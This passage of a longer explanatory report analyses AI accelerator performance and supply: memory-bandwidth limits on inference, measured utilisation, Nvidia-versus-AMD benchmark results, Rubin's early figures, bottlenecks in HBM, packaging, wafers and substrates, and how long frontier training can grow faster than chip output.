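| 64 | 141 | 9,000 | 7% |
| 160 | 77 | 12,400 | 10% |

About 160 requests fill Rubin's 288 GB of memory. Even with unlimited memory, utilisation would level off near 13%, because each extra request adds its own cache to read. Utilisation is much lower with longer texts. At 128,000 tokens, each request's cache takes up 42.9 GB, only five requests fit, and the chip produces fewer than 400 tokens a second in total. Requests of this length are now ordinary. The median request is 140,000 tokens long in AgentX, a test that the chip research firm SemiAnalysis built from recorded sessions of coding agents.

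A chip processes all the tokens in a user's prompt at once, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens takes about 2,000 operations for each byte read from memory, and arithmetic speed becomes the limit. Because reading prompts and writing answers have different limits, large services often read prompts on one group of chips and write answers on another, a method known as disaggregated prefill.

Real systems show the same trade-off between speed for each user and total output. In one setup from SemiAnalysis' inference benchmark, reported in its *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each GPU's output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens a second.

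Designers can also reduce the number of bytes. The Chinese company DeepSeek compresses the key-value cache roughly tenfold with a method called multi-head latent attention. Rubin has a mode that stores each parameter as a 3-bit index into a small table of 8-bit values. Ibarra and colleagues calculate that the 2.8 trillion parameters of the open model Kimi K3 would take 1,094 GB in this mode, compared with almost 1,490 GB in a common 4-bit format. The multiplication still runs in FP8, so the mode reduces memory traffic but not arithmetic.

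### Why bandwidth grows and latency does not

Memory makers raise bandwidth by adding wires or by sending bits faster along each one. A stack of HBM4, the current generation, has 2,048 data wires. Nvidia's Rubin has eight stacks and sends 10.7 billion bits a second along each wire, for a total of 22 trillion bytes a second. AMD reaches 23.3 trillion bytes a second with twelve stacks at 7.6 billion bits a second per wire. Nvidia pushed memory makers well beyond the HBM4 standard to make up for having fewer stacks, according to *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026).

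Latency is the delay between a request for data and the arrival of the first bit. A memory cell holds a bit as a tiny electric charge. To read it, the memory connects a whole row of cells to long wires, and amplifiers need time to tell a one from a zero. Extra memory stacks and faster wires do not shorten this step. Rubin has 2.8 times the bandwidth of the GB300, but Ibarra and colleagues think its memory latency is probably no better.

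Latency matters a great deal when a server handles a single user, but hardly at all in large batches, where the chip can work on other requests while it waits. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips can read 64,000 GB a second from memory, and the open model GLM-5 needs about 21 GB per token in a 4-bit format. If bandwidth were the only limit, the server could generate about 3,000 tokens a second, but the fastest conventional setup that SemiAnalysis had tested reached 256.

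Most of the loss comes from the way GPUs run programs. A model runs as thousands of small programs called kernels, one after another, and each has to start, synchronise and write its results back to memory. TileRT, an open-source engine, compiles the whole model into one kernel that never stops. On the eight-chip server it reached 494 tokens a second in FP8, about a third of what bandwidth would allow in that format. With this design, each server handles only one request at a time.

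Some chips don't use HBM. The CS-3 from the chip maker Cerebras has a processor the size of a whole silicon wafer, with 44 GB of memory on the chip and nearly a thousand times Rubin's memory bandwidth. But 44 GB is too little for even the 70-billion-parameter Llama in FP8, so large models need several wafers. Nvidia sells racks of its Groq chips, which also keep data on the chip, to work alongside Rubin.

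### Links between chips and whole racks

Kimi K3's parameters alone fill six Rubin packages in the 4-bit format. The chips have to exchange intermediate results at every layer, and data moves much more slowly between chips than within one. On AMD's Helios, a rack of 72 MI455X chips, each chip reads its own memory at 23.3 trillion bytes a second. It sends data to the other chips in the rack at 1.8 trillion, and to other racks at about 0.2 trillion.

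Mixture-of-experts models are affected most. The sub-networks, or experts, that a token needs may sit on different chips, so at every layer each chip has to exchange messages with all the others. Fast links connect only eight chips in an ordinary server, but 72 in Nvidia's NVL72 racks. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Research*, an NVL72 can spread a model's experts over 32 chips while generating text, compared with at most eight in a B200 server.

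Spreading the experts also helps with the memory wall. Each chip holds fewer experts, and each expert receives tokens from a larger pool of requests, so each parameter the chip reads is used for more tokens. In *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026), each GPU in a GB200 rack produced almost three times as many tokens as a B200 at 60 tokens a second per user. At 130 tokens a second per user, the rack had almost no advantage and cost more per token, because the batches were small enough for eight chips to handle.

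Memory capacity also affects output. The GB300 has 288 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the GB200 has 192 GB. In a SemiAnalysis test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, a GB300 rack delivered up to 2.83 times the output of a GB200 rack because the extra memory left room for a wider layout. On the model MiniMax M3, however, eight-chip servers outperformed both kinds of rack because the software that distributes requests became the bottleneck.

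Thousands of high-speed copper connections in one rack are hard to build and keep running. In August 2025 nobody had completed a large training run on GB200 racks, and operators complained about unreliable links between the chips. Nvidia removed the internal cables from Rubin's trays, which should cut the time to install a tray from about two hours to five minutes. AMD had already settled on a cabled design for Helios. Helios also has weak signal circuits, so up to 85% of the links between its chips need extra components to restore the signal, more than 550 in each rack. Shan, Nishball and Xie expected these problems to slow production.

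### What chips achieve in training and inference

Training processes long texts in large batches, so it depends less on memory bandwidth than text generation does. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, ran Nvidia's benchmark scripts on Nvidia's internal H100 cluster. These conditions were favourable because the runs were short and Nvidia's engineers had tuned the software for the job. Meta's and Reflection AI's figures, by contrast, come from real training runs.

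| Model and setting | Chips | Format | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), benchmark, January 2024 | 128 H100 | BF16 | 34% |
| The same, December 2024 | 128 H100 | BF16 | 54% |
| The same, December 2024 | 128 H100 | FP8 | 39.5% |
| Llama 3 (405 billion parameters), benchmark | 576 to 2,304 H100 | BF16 | about 54% |
| Llama 3 (405 billion parameters), Meta's pretraining | 16,000 H100 | BF16 | 41% |
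| The same, on sequences of 131,072 tokens | 16,000 H100 | BF16 | 38% |
| Beam, Reflection AI's pretraining, excluding interruptions | 6,144 GB300 | mostly BF16 | 18% |

During 2024, Nvidia's engineers made training in the GPT-3 benchmark more than 50% faster on the same hardware by rewriting the kernels and the code that passes data between chips.

Utilisation is a poor target in itself. The FP8 run used a smaller share of the chip's rated speed than the BF16 run, but the FP8 rating is twice as high, so each chip did about 46% more operations a second. Beam, by contrast, used 18% of a GB300's rating, or about 405 trillion FLOP/s, which is almost exactly what Meta got from each H100, a chip three years older. Part of the reason must be that Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, which spends more time sending data between chips, and part may be that the software for Blackwell was less mature.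 Reflection AI still benefited from this design, because a dense model of Beam's size would have needed about twenty times as much arithmetic per token.

Inference runs at far lower utilisation, even under favourable conditions. AMD reported in October 2026 that an MI455X produced 21,333 tokens a second on DeepSeek R1, in a test where all requests are available at the start and nobody is waiting for an answer (PCQuest, *AMD challenges Nvidia with new Instinct MI400 GPUs*). DeepSeek R1 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so each token takes about 74 billion FLOP. The chip therefore did about 1,600 trillion FLOP/s on the answers, which is 8% of its FP8 rating and 4% of its FP4 rating.

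### How much of the gap software can close

Dan Fu, who leads the kernels team at the cloud company Together AI, used figures like these in his December 2025 reply to Dettmers. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu put utilisation at about 20% for training runs such as those of DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4, and often in single digits for inference. He argued that better software, models designed to suit the chips, and training in FP4 could together yield another tenfold gain. He also argued that the models of 2025 had trained on older chips, so their quality is a poor guide to what the newest clusters can do. The two appeared together in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), where Dettmers again stressed the burden of moving data and Fu stressed the unused capacity.

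For training, the measurements support a smaller gain than Fu's order of magnitude. Going from 20% to the 41% that Meta achieved would double the useful work of every chip, and going to the benchmark's 54% would multiply it by 2.7. Both results are for dense models, and mixture-of-experts models may not get as far because they send more data between chips. A 2.7-fold gain would be worth a great deal of money, but it would happen only once and equals about seven months of growth in the largest training runs at their recent fivefold yearly rate. FP4 training would have to supply most of the rest of Fu's gain.

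Software is still improving. In the November 2026 round of MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark, AMD's results improved by about 20% on unchanged hardware and Nvidia's by 20% to 85%, depending on the test. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* attributes part of this to coding agents that monitor training and adjust kernels. This fits Fu's view on the podcast that agents could already write GPU kernels, which he called the hardest case.

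Single-digit utilisation in inference is weaker evidence of waste. In the Llama example above, perfect software would still leave about 90% of Rubin's arithmetic idle, because the limit is memory. Older chips have also run into limits that software could not lift. Patel, Quilici and Shan found that four months of software updates had not improved the performance of Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, on DeepSeek R1, because it was already close to the limit for that workload. Software can still bring gains for a while after a new model comes out. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, the B200's output per megawatt rose about 1.7-fold in the six weeks after release. To go much further, developers have to change the models so that they do more arithmetic for each byte, as DeepSeek did with its compressed cache. Fu counts such changes as part of the headroom, and on that reading he is right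 that a lot remains, but reaching it takes new models as well as better kernels.

### Nvidia and AMD on the same workloads

Nvidia's GPU software is called CUDA, and AMD's is called ROCm. Most companies that serve open models run an inference engine on top, usually vLLM or SGLang, both open source. SemiAnalysis runs its InferenceX tests on hardware that Nvidia and AMD help provide, and engineers from both companies tune their own entries. The results therefore reflect each company's best public software at the time.

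The February 2026 round of tests covered nearly 1,000 GPUs, with DeepSeek R1 as the main model. In FP8, AMD's MI355X was competitive with Nvidia's B200 when both ran SGLang. The MI355X fell well behind when the tests combined three techniques that the leading AI companies use together: 4-bit arithmetic, separate chips for prompts and answers, and the model's experts spread over many chips. Each technique worked reasonably well on AMD alone. Patel, Quilici and Shan attributed the gap to ROCm, AMD's GPU software, because their theoretical model had predicted much better results from the same hardware.

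The release of DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 tested how quickly Nvidia and AMD could support a new model design. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) tracked the model's performance on both companies' chips from the first day in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*. Most of the published setups for Nvidia's newer chips worked immediately. On AMD's MI355X, the model's native 4-bit version would not run, and the 8-bit version gave each user only one or two tokens a second, slower than people read. AMD's code had no fast kernels for several of the model's new parts, so it used generic ones. After 26 days of rewriting, output per GPU had risen from 20 to 2,256 tokens a second, according to SemiAnalysis, though this hundredfold gain mostly reflects how poor the starting point was. By then AMD had overtaken Nvidia's H200 at lower speeds, but Nvidia's GB300 racks were still ahead.

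Nvidia had trouble too, with its own engine, TensorRT-LLM. One of its kernels assumed that each token was represented by 4,096 numbers, while V4 Pro uses 7,168, so a check in the kernel stopped the model from running. Nvidia's engineers deleted the check. For more than a week the engine ran without crashing but produced garbage, until SemiAnalysis wrote the fix. Nvidia's quick start on V4 came from vLLM and SGLang, whose developers work on CUDA first.

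By August AMD had closed part of the gap. That month SemiAnalysis launched AgentX, which *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes as the first fully open benchmark of coding agents with contexts of a million tokens. On Kimi K3, the MI355X beat a GB300 rack on performance per dollar when complete answers took between 40 and 60 seconds, but only with ATOM, AMD's own engine. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* cautions that customers who use vLLM would not see that result. On another model, GLM 5.3, Nvidia's chips produced tokens up to five times more cheaply at 150 tokens a second per user, a difference AMD could not have eliminated even by giving its chips away.

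The MI455X temporarily makes AMD's software work harder because its instruction set is new. AMD has to write and test separate kernels for it, whereas Rubin can run kernels written for Blackwell. Shan, Nishball and Xie estimate that AMD's engineers also have less than a tenth as much stable test hardware as Nvidia's.

### Vera Rubin's first results

Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera processors, has produced speed-ups over Blackwell ranging from twofold to thirtyfold. Nvidia's claim of a tenfold gain per megawatt on DeepSeek R1 comes from a test by the cloud company CoreWeave, and Ibarra and colleagues traced the gain to a comparison with a GB200 baseline from 2025. They found a much smaller lead when they compared CoreWeave's numbers, which they had not verified, with their own July 2026 measurements of the GB300.

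Later results come from other workloads. Cognition, a CoreWeave customer that makes the coding agent Devin, moved production work to Rubin in the autumn, the Russian site iXBT reported in *Покупать физический сервер необязательно* (2026). ServerNews covered Nvidia's MLPerf results in *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1*. Nvidia also ran AgentX itself, but SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed that result, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

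| Who measured | Workload | Baseline | Rubin's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Training, MLPerf v6.1 | GB300 | up to 2× per GPU |
| CoreWeave, re-analysed by SemiAnalysis | DeepSeek R1, up to 100 tokens/s per user | GB300, July 2026 software | about 2× per megawatt |
| CoreWeave, re-analysed by SemiAnalysis | DeepSeek R1, around 200 tokens/s per user | GB300, July 2026 software | about 4× per megawatt |
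| CoreWeave and Cognition | Reinforcement learning | GB200 | 3.8× per GPU |
| CoreWeave and Cognition | Inference with Cognition's SWE-2 model | GB200 | up to 4.8× total output |
| Nvidia | AgentX coding sessions | GB300 | up to 30× per megawatt |

Rubin's lead over Blackwell is smallest in training and large-batch inference, where it is about twofold, close to the rise in arithmetic ratings. The lead grows as batches shrink and each user's speed rises, because Rubin's extra bandwidth matters most there. The largest ratios come from speeds at the limit of Blackwell's workable range, such as 300 tokens a second per user on the GB300, where almost any newer chip would look many times better. A company that serves ordinary chat traffic would probably see a gain nearer the lower figures.

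AMD claims the MI455X beat Rubin's published result by up to 30% in the DeepSeek R1 test that gave 21,333 tokens a second. AMD ran the test in its own laboratory in October 2026 and compared its result with a score Nvidia had submitted earlier, so Nvidia had had less time to tune its software. There is even less evidence for training. AMD's largest entry in the November round of MLPerf used 128 MI355X chips, while Nvidia's used 10,240 GB300s and Google's used 8,192 TPUs.

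## What limits the number of AI chips made

In November 2026, a company that placed a new order for servers with Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, faced a wait of 26 to 40 weeks. For the GB300, which pairs the GPU with an Nvidia processor, the wait was 14 to 26 weeks. The figures come from eTeknix's *New NVIDIA B300 Chip Orders Face Up to 40-Week Delays*, which cites supply-chain sources quoted by the Taiwanese newspaper China Times. Nvidia cannot shorten these waits alone. Each accelerator needs logic dies, memory stacks, packaging, a substrate and testing, nearly all of which Nvidia buys from other companies, and a shortage of any one of them holds up the rest:

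**accelerators made = the smallest of (logic dies ÷ dies per chip), (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip), packaging capacity, substrates and testing capacity**

If memory makers can supply stacks for only ten million chips, making more logic dies will not raise output above ten million. Spending to expand the production step with the least capacity adds chips only until another step becomes the limit.

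### From wafer to server

TSMC makes the logic dies, which do the arithmetic, on silicon wafers 300 millimetres across. About 60 dies the size of the H100's fit on one wafer. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the guide to its data on chip components, estimates that 50–85% of dies made with advanced processes work, with large dies failing more often than small ones. Each Rubin chip needs two dies about the size of the H100's, so one wafer yields roughly 15 to 25 Rubin chips. At Epoch AI's median price of $20,000 for a 3-nanometre wafer, the logic dies for each chip cost between $800 and $1,300.

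Each HBM stack has several dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, on top of a base die that connects them to the processor. TSMC mounts the stacks and the logic dies side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with much denser wiring than a conventional package allows. Epoch AI assumes that 95–99% of packages made with the simpler version of CoWoS work, and a smaller share of those made with the version that Blackwell uses. When a package fails, the manufacturer loses the logic dies and memory inside it, so at a 95% packaging yield it needs about 5% more of both.

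Assembly companies such as Amkor and SPIL attach the module to a substrate, a layered board that spreads the module's tiny contacts out to the spacing of an ordinary circuit board. KYEC of Taiwan tests nearly all of Nvidia's accelerators. Foxconn, Quanta and other manufacturers then build them into servers and racks. Epoch AI estimates that an accelerator ships about ten weeks after its wafer is finished and about eight weeks after packaging begins. A 40-week wait must therefore include a lot of time in a queue.

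Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared how concentrated each step of the supply chain is, using the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. The index adds up the squares of all suppliers' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. HBM scores 4,174, the same as a market with 2.4 suppliers of equal size. Advanced packaging scores 8,100 from one supplier's 90% share alone. Leading-edge lithography, where ASML has a monopoly, scores 10,000, and cloud computing scores 1,410.

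The last column of the table shows the time between the announcement of recent projects and their planned output. Building can take longer, because some companies began work before announcing their projects.

| Step | Who can do it | Concentration | Time to new capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers, 3 to 5 nm | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel as the main alternatives | TSMC has about 90% | about 1½ years for another 3 nm factory |
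| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | index of 4,174 | shortage expected through 2027 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with Amkor, SPIL and Intel expanding | index of 8,100 | 2 to 2½ years |
| Substrates | Ibiden, Unimicron, Samsung Electro-Mechanics, Kinsus and a few others | a handful of makers | under 1 year for first output, nearly 2 for the full amount |
| Testing | KYEC for nearly all Nvidia chips | one main supplier for Nvidia | about 6 months, at a plant already planned |
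| Servers and racks | Foxconn, Quanta, Pegatron and others | many makers | varies |

Developing a new manufacturing process and bringing it into production takes much longer than building a new factory for an existing process. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that developing the company's next process, A14, building its factories and reaching high volume takes five to seven years.

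### What AI chips used up in 2025

Epoch AI's main estimate is that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its 3-to-5-nanometre wafers. A quarter-by-quarter version, which assumes a shorter delay between wafer and finished chip, gives 87% for packaging, 90% for HBM and 10% for wafers.

None of the four designers publishes how many chips it makes, so Epoch AI estimated unit sales from revenue. It then added chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not yet sold, based on the inventories in their accounts, and chips that Nvidia could not sell because of export controls. To estimate demand for each component, it multiplied the totals by each chip's die size and memory, allowing for expected losses. It assigned that demand to the quarter when the factories would have used the components.

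World supply needed a different method for each component:

- For wafers, Epoch AI divided TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer, then scaled the result up for TSMC's share of the market.
- For packaging, which TSMC does not disclose, it took analysts' estimates of monthly capacity at the end of each year and drew a straight line between them.
- For HBM, it started from Micron's figure of $35 billion for the whole market in 2025.

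Epoch AI ran the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, such as yields and prices. The results are close to outside estimates. TrendForce, a market research firm, estimated Nvidia's share of HBM at 68%, compared with Epoch AI's 69%, and JP Morgan estimated that AMD used 52,000 packaging wafers, compared with Epoch AI's 55,000. These checks are not fully independent, because some of the firms, including TrendForce, also supplied the packaging capacity figures. The annual totals are more reliable than the quarterly figures, which depend heavily on the assumed delays.

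| Component | Four designers' share of supply, 2025 | Nvidia's share, 2025 | Spending, 2024 | Spending, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 90% | 69% | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion |
| CoWoS packaging | 87% | 59% | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion |
| Logic wafers, 3 to 5 nm | 10% | 7% | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Circuit boards, power parts and other items | not estimated | not estimated | $2.8 billion | $5.3 billion |
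| Total | | | $22.0 billion | $52.1 billion |

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounts for nearly two thirds of the $30 billion increase. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) attributes this to the amount of memory in each chip. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 GB, compared with 141 GB in the H200, so Nvidia needs about twice as much HBM to make the same number of chips.

A high share of supply does not prove a shortage, because few products other than AI accelerators use HBM or CoWoS, and the four designers would take most of both even if supply were plentiful. The share does show where a designer could get more. With 10% of the wafers, AI chip designers can still take capacity from phones and PCs if TSMC agrees. With 90% or more of the HBM already going to AI chips, a designer can get more only if a memory maker produces more or another AI chip designer gets less. The evidence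 that HBM was short is that all three suppliers had sold nearly everything they could make. According to Epoch AI, some customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the ASML machines.

Component prices did not limit production. Epoch AI estimates that the parts of an H200 cost $3,480, while the slightly older H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023. Nvidia could have paid twice as much for memory and still made a large profit on every chip. This fits Akimitsu's argument that the danger in a concentrated supply chain is losing an input altogether, because a higher price for that input barely changes the cost of the final product.

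### How the tightest step moved from packaging to memory

The four designers' shares of packaging and HBM changed places within a year:

| Quarter | Share of CoWoS packaging | Share of HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| First quarter of 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 86% | 92% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 84% | 97% |

The packaging shortage eased because TSMC expanded capacity quickly. Its CoWoS packaging capacity was about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 37,500 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025, based on the midpoints of the estimates in Epoch AI's guide. Analysts expected about 100,000 by the end of 2026, so growth would slow from 2.6-fold in 2024 to 1.4-fold in 2026. Each new generation of chips also uses a larger interposer, so fewer chips fit on each packaging wafer.

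HBM supply tightened partly because Chinese companies, already large buyers, stockpiled it before American export controls took effect at the end of 2024. Their purchases then fell sharply, which freed supply for American designers, but Nvidia's switch to Blackwell used up more than was freed. The value of the HBM that Nvidia used nearly tripled, from $8.4 billion in 2024 to $24.3 billion in 2025, while the world market doubled.

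HBM also takes capacity from ordinary memory. Memory makers use the same factories and the same kind of wafer for both, but an HBM wafer holds fewer usable bits. Part of each die goes to the vertical connections that run through the stack, and one faulty die can spoil the others stacked with it. In 2024 Micron told investors that its HBM3E took about three times as many wafers as standard DDR5 memory for the same number of bits. At that ratio, moving wafers to HBM removes about three bits of ordinary memory for each bit of HBM it adds.

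Makers of phones, PCs and graphics cards bear much of the burden. eTeknix reported that memory makers were favouring memory for servers over GDDR7, which is used in graphics cards, and that Nvidia might have to delay its next consumer cards as a result. In July Wei told investors that rising component prices were hurting makers of cheaper consumer products.

Higher prices for ordinary memory also give memory makers less reason to switch more capacity to HBM. According to a summary carried by I-Connect007 (2026), TrendForce forecast in August 2026 that DRAM would stay in short supply through 2027, and reported that the shortage had led Nvidia to reduce the amount of HBM planned for Rubin Ultra. TrendForce was also unsure when memory makers would finish validating HBM4E, the generation of HBM after the one Rubin uses. Chip designers can respond to a memory shortage by putting less memory on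 each chip. This allows more chips to be made, but each one is worse at inference, where memory usually limits speed.

### Why wafers and substrates may be next

Blackwell uses TSMC's 5-nanometre family of processes, and Rubin moves to 3 nanometres. Phones already use much of this capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Apple alone probably took more 3-nanometre wafers in 2025 than all four AI chip designers together. Memory makers have also begun ordering base dies for HBM in the same process, according to AlphaSense's summary of TSMC's April call, *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings* (2026). Wei also reported rising demand for ordinary processors (CPUs), which AI agents use heavily when they run programs. He added that almost all CPU suppliers are TSMC customers and that their chips use the same kind of leading-edge processes as AI accelerators.

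Nvidia's plans show how far the 10% share could rise. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* cites a Fubon Research forecast that Nvidia will supply 12.4 million data-centre GPUs in 2028, up from 8.2 million in 2026. If each had two dies like Rubin's, Nvidia would need between 490,000 and 830,000 wafers a year. Epoch AI puts the world's output of 3-nanometre wafers at 445,000 in the last quarter of 2025, or 1.8 million a year at that rate. Nvidia's GPUs alone would take between a quarter and a half of that output. The real share will depend on how many dies each chip has, how many chips move to a newer process and how much TSMC expands.

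TSMC is adding 3-nanometre capacity at an unusual pace. Wei said on the October call, transcribed by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that the company normally stops expanding a process once it reaches the planned output. This time it is building four more factories. One in Tainan should start volume production in the first half of 2027, one in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, a second in Tainan in the first half of 2028, and one in Japan during 2028. TSMC had not mentioned the second Tainan factory in July, so it expects to go from announcement to production in about a year and a half.

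Until those factories open, TSMC is converting 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre work. This adds capacity for Rubin but reduces it for Blackwell, which may lengthen the wait for the B300, though eTeknix attributes the waits only to strong demand. The supply of equipment may also limit TSMC's expansion. Its finance chief, Wendell Huang, foresaw no bottlenecks in July but described the equipment supply as tight in October.

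An analyst on the July call assumed that demand for 3-nanometre and newer wafers exceeded supply by 30–50% and asked whether the gap was larger. Wei gave no figure, saying only that it was "very big". Six months earlier, TSMC's management had named the company's own wafer supply, rather than electricity, as the main bottleneck for AI, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. TSMC has an interest in stressing the shortage, because a shortage helps justify record spending to shareholders. But the company is also raising its 2026 capital budget to $60–64 billion, which would be an expensive mistake if the demand were not there.

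Packaging has also become tight again. Wei told analysts in July that TSMC's packaging capacity was limiting its customers' growth, and he welcomed Intel's rival method, EMIB-T, because more packaging elsewhere would let TSMC sell more wafers. Epoch AI's data show one tight production step at a time through 2025, but in 2026 suppliers reported simultaneous shortages of wafers, memory, packaging and testing equipment. They even reported shortages of the simple chips that manage power in data centres, which TSMC makes with decades-old processes.

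Demand for substrate capacity rises with both the number of chips and their size. A larger package needs a larger substrate with more layers, which takes more factory time and material to make, according to Tom's Hardware. Rubin Ultra will have four large dies where Rubin has two. If Nvidia sells 50% more GPUs in 2028 than in 2026, as Fubon expects, and each substrate takes 50% more capacity, its substrate makers will need 2.25 times their 2026 capacity. That is close to the 2.5-fold increase over three years that Nvidia has arranged.

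### Rubin's ramp and Nvidia's payments to suppliers

Rubin uses HBM4 but has no more memory than a GB300, so switching production to it raises computing power without using more HBM per chip. However, each Rubin chip needs two 3-nanometre dies, so the switch moves some of the supply constraint from memory to wafers.

Nvidia pays suppliers in advance because building a factory that opens in 2028 is risky for its owner. If demand for AI chips fell before then, a substrate maker would be left with a factory that few other customers need. Nvidia takes on much of that risk by paying part of the cost or promising to buy the output, and in return the supplier reserves capacity for it. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's outstanding commitments for supply and manufacturing capacity had reached $279 billion by July 2026. That is more than five times what all four designers spent on chip components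 in 2025, though the commitments may run for several years and cover other parts as well.

Nvidia announced further agreements on 21 October and 17 November 2026. Its press release of 17 November covers the deal with Kinsus, and the Azerbaijani news agency Trend (2026) summarised the rest of that day's announcements.

| Supplier | What it will add | When |
|---|---|---|
| KYEC | Testing capacity for Nvidia doubles from 2026 to 2027; Nvidia is paying $1.1 billion to reserve space at an American plant | Singapore from February 2027, United States from April 2027 |
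| SPIL | 15 times as many optical engines, which send data between chips as light | mid-2027, with a further doubling by the end of 2028 |
| Ibiden, Unimicron, Samsung Electro-Mechanics | Most of a 2.5-fold rise in Nvidia's substrate capacity | over three years; Unimicron starts in the second quarter of 2027 and reaches full capacity by mid-2028 |
| Kinsus | More than 3.5 times the substrate capacity dedicated to Nvidia | starts in the second half of 2027, full amount in the third quarter of 2028 |
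| Amkor | More than four times the interposer capacity, in South Korea | end of 2028 |
| SPIL | New lines for interposers, assembly and testing | mid-2029 |

Amkor's agreements with Nvidia, including one for Arizona, total nearly $3 billion. For SPIL's new packaging lines, Nvidia has promised several billion dollars.

Only testing, optical engines and the first new substrates arrive in time to help in 2027, and most of the packaging arrives in late 2028 or 2029. These delays are shorter than those for a new manufacturing process but longer than a generation of AI models, so an AI developer that wants more chips next year depends almost entirely on decisions that suppliers made in 2025 and early 2026. The agreements increase the industry's total output when Nvidia's money pays for a new line, but when Nvidia reserves space that a supplier would have built anyway, they only shift chips from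 other buyers to Nvidia. The announcements do not distinguish between these cases.

### Why a latecomer cannot simply outbid Nvidia

TSMC keeps its wafer prices below what the market would bear and does not sell to whoever offers the most. Wei told analysts that TSMC could have raised prices four- or fivefold but that its customers would not survive it. The company earned a gross margin of 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, while Wei put one memory company's at 86%. Because price does not determine who gets the wafers, TSMC has to decide, and Wei described working with customers to balance supply among CPUs, GPUs and other AI chips.

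TSMC also checks customers' forecasts by finding out whether the data centres for the chips are being built. Wei observed that the forecasts might each be sincere but could not all be true, since every chief executive plans to gain market share. A designer with large, visible projects can prove its demand more easily than a newcomer.

Wei estimated that switching to another manufacturer takes about five years, because the customer has to learn the new process, make test chips, adapt its designs and wait for the factory to prepare capacity. Packaging is easier to move to another company. Google has reportedly reserved Intel packaging capacity for more than three million TPUs, but only for 2028.

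A latecomer also needs every component at once. If it finds spare wafers at TSMC in 2027 but no HBM, it can't make any accelerators and still has to pay for the wafers. Nvidia's commitments cover nearly every stage from wafers to testing, so a single missing part is much less likely to stop it.

AMD is an established but much smaller customer. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 9% of CoWoS capacity and 7% of HBM in 2025. In May 2026 AMD announced an investment of more than $10 billion in chip packaging and manufacturing in Taiwan, and in October chief executive Lisa Su promised to increase it. Tom's Hardware reports that AMD is working with TSMC, memory makers and substrate suppliers to raise production substantially in 2027. It is not public how much of their capacity AMD has reserved.

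In 2025, AMD was probably limited more by a lack of customers than by supply. Its stock of finished products roughly doubled that year, to $2.2 billion. Epoch AI suspects that unsold Instinct accelerators were part of the increase, because the MI325X sold less well than expected and export controls blocked another model.

Each AMD MI455X needs 50% more HBM stacks than a Rubin. Its compute dies use TSMC's 2-nanometre process, so AMD avoids some of the competition for 3-nanometre wafers but has to compete with phone makers for 2-nanometre ones. The 2-nanometre process supplied only 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, though TSMC expects to more than double its capacity in 2027. If demand for the MI455X exceeds AMD's plans, memory is likely to limit production before logic does, and the memory makers have already sold nearly all they can produce.

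## How long training can grow faster than chip supply

According to Epoch AI's dashboard of 5 November 2026, the computing power of frontier training runs has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, while that of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year. At these rates, the largest run's share of supply doubles every year, which can continue only while the share is small.

The 2.5-fold rate counts new chips, but a training run can also use chips bought earlier. That installed stock has grown a little faster than sales. Emberson estimated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that it has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes a roughly sixfold rise in sales in 2023. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that it grew 2.6-fold in the latest year, almost the same rate as sales. Sales growth may be slowing further,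 but Epoch AI cautions that the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia started to record revenue from Rubin.

### When a doubling share reaches its ceiling

The time left depends on where the share starts, what ceiling it runs into and how fast it grows:

**years to the ceiling = log(ceiling ÷ starting share) ÷ log(training growth ÷ supply growth)**

According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, a frontier run uses about 2.5% of the world's installed capacity while it is running. Reaching 50% would require a 20-fold increase, which would take about 4.3 years if the share doubled every year.

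| Largest run's share at the start | Years to reach 10% | Years to reach 50% | Years to reach 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.3 | 5.6 | 6.6 |
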